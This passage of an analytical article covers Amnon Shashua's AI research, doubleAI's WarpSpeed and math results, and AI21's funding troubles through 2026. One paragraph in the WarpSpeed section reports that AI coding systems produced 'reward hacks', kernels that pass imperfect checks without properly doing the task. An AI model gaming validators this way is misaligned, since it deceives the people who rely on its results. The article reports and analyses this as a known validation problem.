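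Their proof assumes that the model has at least some fixed probability γ of proposing a correct next step, however long the chain is, and that after following a wrong path for long enough, it can identify the last correct step. If chains are shorter than T_max, the search succeeds with probability at least 1 − 4δ and may need up to ln(T_max/δ)/γ attempts at each step, rounded up.

With γ = 0.2, T_max = 100 and δ = 0.01, that means at most 47 attempts per step and 4,554 dead ends in total, for at least a 96% chance of success. A model that had to get every step right the first time would have practically no chance. But the basic theorem also requires near-perfect backtracking, with at most one error in 100,000 cases in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua said they could relax this requirement considerably, because going back too few steps only takes extra time, though going back too far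 must remain rare.

They suggested that the method could be a step towards "super-intelligent systems", because a machine could explore reasoning trees deeper and wider than people can. This is narrower than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses the best human experts. They described their assumptions as "mild and realistic" but left testing them on natural problems to later work.

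### Does the chance of a correct step hold up?

The guarantee is lost if γ shrinks as the chain grows. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, designed a test to measure this. ("OOD", or out-of-distribution, reasoning means reasoning about problems unlike those in the training data.)

They generated random logical formulas with many terms, each depending on three of twelve bits and on a switch that turns the term on or off. A model received the correct terms up to some point, and 32 examples of the formula's output, and had to identify the next term. A random guess would be right once in 220 attempts. The earlier terms scramble the outputs, so the model has to calculate their effect and remove it. A longer formula requires more calculation at each step, but not more examples.

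Koplow and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to write and run code. The table gives the number of correct answers out of the requests the models completed.

| Earlier terms given | Sol without code | Sol with code | Opus without code | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
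| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

On this task, the assumption about γ fails badly for a language model on its own but holds over the range tested when the model can run code. An experiment with two smaller Qwen models showed that the benefit came from running the code. After a successful step, Koplow and colleagues let the models keep the program they had written but stopped them from running it. Accuracy on the next step fell to about chance, and three opportunities to revise the answer did not help.

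This is only partly a test of the Diligent Learner. Nobody had trained these models by its method, and the test did not involve backtracking. Each "step" also contained a calculation that grew with the length of the formula, which a sensible reasoner might split into smaller steps. Even so, the models were free to work through the calculation in words and usually failed, so it would be unwise to assume a constant γ without measuring it. The result also fits Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's 2024 argument that systems should combine a language model with other parts.

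### Can reinforcement learning teach backtracking?

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) confirmed one of the Diligent Learner paper's criticisms and challenged another. They studied a simple model that looks for a target in a maze with W branches. Each branch has K sections in a row, and L parallel paths cross each section.

A model trained to imitate only the shortest routes has no examples of dead ends. When backing out of a wrong branch, it repeatedly reaches points with one way out and L ways back in, so it wanders. Wei and Kim proved that its expected search time grows in proportion to W × L^K. After reinforcement learning that rewards reaching the target and penalises long routes, the time grows only in proportion to W × K. With three branches (W), ten sections (K) and five parallel paths (L), W × L^K is about 29 million, while W × K is 30.

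This supports the criticism of supervised fine-tuning. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had also seen "no good reason" to expect backtracking to emerge from reinforcement learning on their own path-finding problem, and in Wei and Kim's maze it does. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Wei and Kim let each attempt continue until it reached the target, so every attempt eventually earned a reward and there was always something to reinforce. Their model is also far simpler than a Transformer. They found that another model could learn efficient backtracking by imitating the routes of the model trained by reinforcement learning, which agrees with Shashua's view that training data should include failed attempts.

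General reasoning models can now do far more than they could in July 2025. Koplow and colleagues write that reported solutions to open problems, such as the one OpenAI released in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, suggest that these models can, to some extent, reason beyond their training data. The sharp failures that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua described were real, but they poorly predicted how much the models would improve.

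### WarpSpeed

doubleAI's main practical evidence is WarpSpeed, a system that rewrites kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. In March 2026 doubleAI announced that WarpSpeed had rewritten those in cuGraph, Nvidia's library for analysing networks of connected data. The new versions were on average 3.6 times as fast as code that Nvidia's engineers had refined over a decade, according to Schweiger (2026), in *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA’s GPU Code*. Every kernel tested became faster, and 55% of the algorithms ran more than twice as fast.

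According to doubleAI, leading coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, produced faulty solutions in about 40% of the tasks, even when they had cuGraph's own tests. Schweiger reported that Shashua attributed this to current language models collapsing when data is scarce and validation is complex. Shashua also returned to the shortage of experts, saying, "Humanity's progress is bottlenecked by experts."

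In May, doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) compared WarpSpeed with a system from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Both had worked on the same 235 kernels, which Nvidia had drawn from real AI models.

| | WarpSpeed | Cursor's system |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | One day | Three weeks |
| Kernels faster than Nvidia's optimised baseline | 90% | 63% |
| Average speed relative to the baseline | 2.24 times | 1.38 times |

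Cursor had reported the same average gain, 38%, using 27 Nvidia processors. The running times do not show which system used less computing power, but WarpSpeed's kernels were clearly faster. The best of its low-precision kernels, which save work by using less exact numbers, ran 14.9 times as fast as the baseline.

These tasks suit PAC reasoning unusually well because a slower program already gives the right answers and a computer can generate almost unlimited new test inputs. Validation is still not easy. doubleAI found that some of Cursor's kernels contained "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task, even though Nvidia had already taken precautions against them, such as clearing stored data between runs. Both systems had optimised their kernels against the same imperfect checks. The theory depends on reliable validators and a reliable oracle, but a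 powerful search is also good at finding their mistakes, so more computing power could make a weak validator more dangerous.

WarpSpeed is strong evidence for Shashua's practical claim that a specialised system with careful verification can beat general coding agents at expert work. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because PAC reasoning offers a guarantee of correctness, not speed, and comparing complete products cannot show how much PAC reasoning or the Diligent Learner contributed.

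It is also unclear whether WarpSpeed relies on other companies' general models to propose its code. In the 2024 paper, language models already had a role in writing reference implementations. If WarpSpeed does rely on them, an expert system may not need to be general itself, but doubleAI would still need somebody to build general AI first. Competitors could also add similar verification to the same models.

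## Leaving AI21 Labs and the approach of superintelligence (late 2025 to December 2026)

While doubleAI was raising money, AI21 was discussing a sale. At the end of December 2025, Calcalist reported that Nvidia, already an investor in AI21, was negotiating to buy it for $2 billion to $3 billion. A week later Shashua told Bloomberg, "There are talks with Nvidia, there are talks with others," but said none had gone far enough to discuss in the press.

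That price would have been 40 to 60 times AI21's annual revenue, which Calcalist's *There are talks with Nvidia and others* estimated at about $50 million, largely unchanged since 2023. AI21 had shelved plans to expand, and its workforce had shrunk from 260 in 2023 to about 200. Calcalist thought a buyer would mainly want the researchers, in which case Nvidia would have been paying $10 million to $15 million per employee. Nvidia had not bought AI21 by July 2026.

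### How much money AI21 had raised

For much of 2025, news reports said AI21 had raised $300 million in a Series D round led by Google and Nvidia. According to Calcalist, that round never closed, and the company's last completed fundraising was the November 2023 extension of its Series C.

In July 2026, Orbach (2026) nevertheless included the $300 million again, putting AI21's total funding at about $636 million in *After layoffs of more than 60% of the employees*, a Hebrew report also from Calcalist. Orbach gave no sign that the Series D had closed after January, and the layoffs that spring make it less likely that AI21 had just received $300 million. Without the Series D, the total is $336 million, which matches the figure reported at the end of 2024. Calcalist's January article gave a total of only $208 million, but CTech had earlier reported this as the size of the Series C alone, and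 AI21 had raised at least $64 million before that round. The best estimate is therefore about $336 million.

### Layoffs and Shashua's departure

In May 2026 AI21 announced it was cutting its staff from 180 to 70 and moving to a new line of work. It also signed an agreement worth tens of millions of dollars with Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. On 7 July Orbach reported that Shashua had told AI21 he intended to leave the company and its board.

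Two weeks later, asked whether Israel was struggling to lead in AI, Shashua said that he had taken a step back from AI21 three or four years earlier and had now made it formal, Shahaf (2026) reports in *Amnon Shashua*. That would put the change between mid-2022 and mid-2023. But in August 2023 he invested in AI21's new funding round, and in September he was promoting the company as the "Mobileye of AI". In January 2026 he was still its chairman and spoke publicly about its possible sale.

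Both accounts can be true. Shashua never ran AI21 day to day, and he founded doubleAI in 2023, so he may well have been giving AI21 much less of his time. As chairman, he still shared responsibility for its strategy and finances. Public reports do not show how much he took part in the decisions that led to the layoffs, or whether the layoffs led him to leave. His statement also came when it suited him to distance himself from a company in trouble.

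In Gilead's *We went through five stages of grief in an hour* (2026), a Hebrew interview with Globes in November, Shoham and Goshen described the parting from Shashua as healthy and discussed the mistakes they had made. By then AI21 had changed its business focus four times and had a new product, which Nvidia had welcomed. The repeated changes suggest that AI21 had problems beyond having less money than its rivals, although a company with less money also has less time to find a market.

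Shashua announced on 23 July that he would also give up running Mobileye, after 27 years, and its shares fell by about 17% that day. He told reporters that he was originally a scientist and entrepreneur, and that he would concentrate on technology and strategy while someone else managed the company's growth. Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* (2026) reported that OrCam had lost an estimated 90% of its value and that his digital bank, One Zero, had accumulated losses of 1.2 billion shekels. People familiar with his plans told Globes that he was leaving to focus on doubleAI rather than to retire, because it had progressed more slowly than planned and needed his attention as a researcher.

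### The "longest path" result

In October 2026 Shashua announced on X that doubleAI had made a mathematical breakthrough. Globes' *As AI cos make math breakthroughs not everyone is cheering* (2026) reported that the company had solved the longest path problem, which had been open for 38 years. It described the problem as finding the longest route through a graph without returning to the same point. A graph is a network of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges).

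doubleAI did not solve that problem. Finding the longest path in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Such a method would prove that P = NP and so settle one of the Millennium Prize problems. NEWSru.co.il's *Israeli startup challenges the giants of the AI industry in solving mathematical problems* (2026), in Russian, was more accurate. It said that doubleAI had advanced a problem about the girth of regular graphs.

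The girth of a graph is the length of its shortest cycle, a route that returns to its starting point without repeating any other vertex. In a d-regular graph, every vertex has exactly d edges. Mathematicians want to know how large the girth of a d-regular graph with n vertices can be when d is fixed.

The length of the shortest cycle has a simple upper limit. Any vertex leads to d others in one step, and each of these leads to d − 1 more, so there are at least (d − 1)^R routes of R steps. If the graph has no short cycles, these routes must all end at different vertices, because two routes that met would form a cycle. Since the graph has only n vertices, routes must start meeting once R reaches about log_(d−1) n, the logarithm of n to base d − 1. The shortest cycle can therefore be at most about twice that long.

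The harder task is to build graphs that come close to this limit. Kadria and Roditty (2026), in *A Tight Space Lower Bound for Pivot-Based Distance Oracles*, give the history and state the new theorem, which they credit to doubleAI's system, Double Agent. Let d = q³ + 1, where q is a power of a prime number. Then there are arbitrarily large d-regular graphs with girth at least

(8/5) × log_(d−1) n − C,

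where C depends only on d. The construction is explicit, so it gives a recipe for the graphs and does not merely show that they exist.

The table compares the known coefficients, with an example for d = 9 and n = 8^15 (about 35 trillion). The example ignores the constants and the fact that the constructions cover different degrees.

| | Coefficient of log_(d−1) n | Girth in the example |
|---|---|---|
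| Erdős and Sachs, 1963 | 1 | 15 |
| Lubotzky, Phillips and Sarnak, 1988 | 4/3 | 20 |
| Double Agent, 2026 | 8/5 | 24 |
| Upper limit | 2 | 30 |

"Advanced" is the right word. Nobody had improved the coefficient since 1988, but the new theorem covers only certain degrees, beginning with 9, 28, 65 and 126, and Kadria and Roditty still treat it as a conjecture that some graphs reach a coefficient of 2. doubleAI's own web address for the result also describes it as "advancing" a decades-old problem. It is unclear whether Shashua or Globes coined the name "longest path problem".

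Kadria and Roditty, computer scientists at Bar-Ilan University, soon used the theorem in their work on distance oracles, compact data structures that quickly estimate the distance between two vertices. They asked how much storage a common type of oracle needs for a graph with m edges if its estimates can be up to three times the true distance. If the conjecture is true, it needs at least about m^1.5. Using Double Agent's graphs, they proved a lower bound of about m^1.4 without any unproven assumption. The same argument with the 1988 graphs gives only about m^1.33.

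According to NEWSru.co.il, Double Agent checked its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from its formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches the claim in the accompanying paper. At doubleAI, a human scientist also chose the direction of the search and checked the conditions.

### What $2,000 bought

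Shashua said the result cost no more than $2,000, mostly for the AI agents' tokens. Globes' *Shashua* (2026) reported an estimate that OpenAI had spent several thousand times as much on each of its own problems. That may be roughly right for the Navier–Stokes problem, which took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars, but it is wrong for most of OpenAI's work. Globes also reported that OpenAI had just published 722 results, almost all from a single agent and usually from a single prompt. The average solution used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

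The $2,000 also excludes the cost of developing Double Agent, and doubleAI had raised more than $200 million. The figure still shows that a small company can afford to run such a search. Globes wrote that the problem had challenged OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models, which would favour doubleAI's method, but it did not describe how anyone had tested them.

A week later doubleAI opened early access to Maxwell, its first commercial product. Maxwell changes how software runs on its processors without changing the source code. According to Globes' *Amnon Shashua's doubleAI unveils code execution model* (2026), a separate "verifier" accepts only generated code that it can prove correct, and doubleAI also uses the verifier for mathematical proofs. Shashua called Maxwell the first AI that "works for the machine, rather than for the programmer".

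### Computing power and the Israeli economy

On 13 October, at a conference held by the accounting firm EY, Shashua said Israel had succeeded in high technology because innovation in computer science used to require only clever and adaptable people, whereas AI also requires huge investment in computing. He thought the government could build a supercomputer or subsidise companies' computing costs, but said it had taken "no concrete steps on the ground yet". Many Israeli entrepreneurs were therefore founding their companies in the United States, where there was more money.

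This goes further than his 2023 request for 100 to 200 million shekels a year. He now said that AI called for a "completely different order of magnitude" of spending. AI21's history gives him some support, since the company entered the market early with good researchers and still could not keep up with competitors that had far more money.

But at the same event Shashua was promoting a mathematical result that had cost $2,000. Yair Snir, whose fund had invested in doubleAI, said he had been frustrated when the cheap and efficient Chinese model DeepSeek appeared, because he would have expected Israel to produce something like it. He backed doubleAI because it was taking a similar approach. The two positions are consistent if cheap searches depend on expensive models that somebody has already trained. But then Israel has to decide whether to pay for training its own models or only for using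 other people's. Shashua did not say which he preferred, and his own company would probably benefit from either subsidy.

His economic remarks that month were about investment and where companies settle. He does not seem to have published any estimate in 2026 of how many jobs AI would replace or how much growth it would bring, or any new argument about its risks. Globes reported that the mathematical breakthroughs had raised fears about the future of mathematicians and the security of encryption, but did not attribute those fears to him.

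### An "AlphaGo Zero moment"

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026), Shashua was more impressed by a less well-known result, a proof by Anthropic's Claude that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant had proposed this in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It means that some polynomials with a simple description cannot be calculated with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. Claude also wrote a 70-page paper explaining its proof.

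Shashua found the method "dumbfounding" and said it "never would have occurred to a human mathematician" to use the tools Claude chose. He called the recent results an "AlphaGo Zero moment" in mathematics, after the Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017 and trained only through self-play. Experts had found its moves alien, and he thought AI was now producing similarly alien mathematics. He considered this far more important than success at Go, because all science depends on mathematics.

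This is a large change from September 2023, when he said language models had a "glass ceiling" and lacked the abstraction needed to invent differential calculus. A new proof is not the same achievement as a new branch of mathematics, but his description of how Claude chose its tools is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot abstract. His February 2024 forecast of great AI mathematicians within five to ten years has held up better, since by his own account AI reached that level in less than three.

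The Hebrew version of the interview, Gilead's *We are facing superintelligence* (2026), took its title from Shashua's words. But his evidence came from mathematics, and he explained why the revolution had not yet spread to software, physics and chemistry. He seems to have meant that AI surpasses the best experts in one field and may later do so in others.

### Search and verification

Shashua argued that the obstacle in those other fields is the lack of absolute verification. He had told the October conference that intelligence has two parts: an intuitive search through ideas under uncertainty, and verification of what the search finds. This is a simpler version of his group's 2024 proposal to add a guarantee of precision to reasoning models' search.

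Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check an entire proof. Programmers can rarely test software on every possible input, and formally proving a program correct requires an exact description of what it should do. In physics and chemistry, the final check is often an experiment, which may be slow, expensive or hard to interpret.

Verification can help in training a model and in deciding which of its finished answers to trust. Shashua told Globes that the large AI companies rely mainly on reinforcement learning, which needs some way to score a model's attempts. A field with fast, reliable checks can supply far more useful practice. It is less clear that a model needs a formal verifier while it is looking for a proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's AI generated the mathematical arguments and that its staff helped to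 formalise them in Lean.

Shashua's account is probably too pessimistic about some kinds of software. doubleAI's WarpSpeed could rely on existing code for the right answers, and Maxwell has a similar advantage because it changes how a program runs, not what it should do. Software that has to satisfy a vague request is much harder to verify. Progress in physics and chemistry may likewise be quicker on questions that a reliable calculation can settle than on questions that need months in a laboratory.

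### Did general models win?

The mathematics that Shashua admires fits poorly with his earlier case for expert systems. In 2024 he and his colleagues wrote that general reasoning models lacked precision and that generality was neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence. But Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol are both general-purpose models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, along with the model's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture.

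That conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century, says that any graph that stays in one piece when any single edge is removed has a collection of cycles that together use every edge exactly twice. According to Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, getting the proof required little more than telling the model not to give up. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon noted that the proof was surprisingly short. OpenAI's AI also settled two problems posed by Paul Erdős in extremal graph theory, the field of doubleAI's result. Double Agent made progress on a difficult question, but the general models have solved more problems and more famous ones.

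Shashua means the comparison with AlphaGo Zero as high praise, but the 2024 paper used that program's successor, AlphaZero, as an example of great skill without intelligence, because it did not learn new skills efficiently during use. By that standard, an AlphaGo Zero moment would not show that Claude is intelligent. The praise suggests that Shashua now cares more about what a system can discover than about whether it meets the paper's definition of intelligence.

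Shashua's own statements suggest the reply that if intelligence combines search with verification, general models should succeed first in mathematics, where results can be fully verified. Their success would support his theory, and expert systems would be needed most in fields where somebody still has to build the verifier. He could add that doubleAI obtained its theorem for $2,000.

This is a good defence of verification but a weaker defence of specialised AI. The large companies can use Lean too, and specialised AI no longer has a clear cost advantage when a typical OpenAI result takes one agent and three hours' worth of computing. doubleAI may also depend on its rivals. Globes wrote that doubleAI does not rely "solely" on agents from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which implies that it partly relies on them, although Snir told Globes that it develops its own models.

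Shashua's position would be stronger if doubleAI kept beating general models in fields where answers are hard to check. WarpSpeed produced more reliable code than leading general agents, but doubleAI announced that comparison in March 2026, four months before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.
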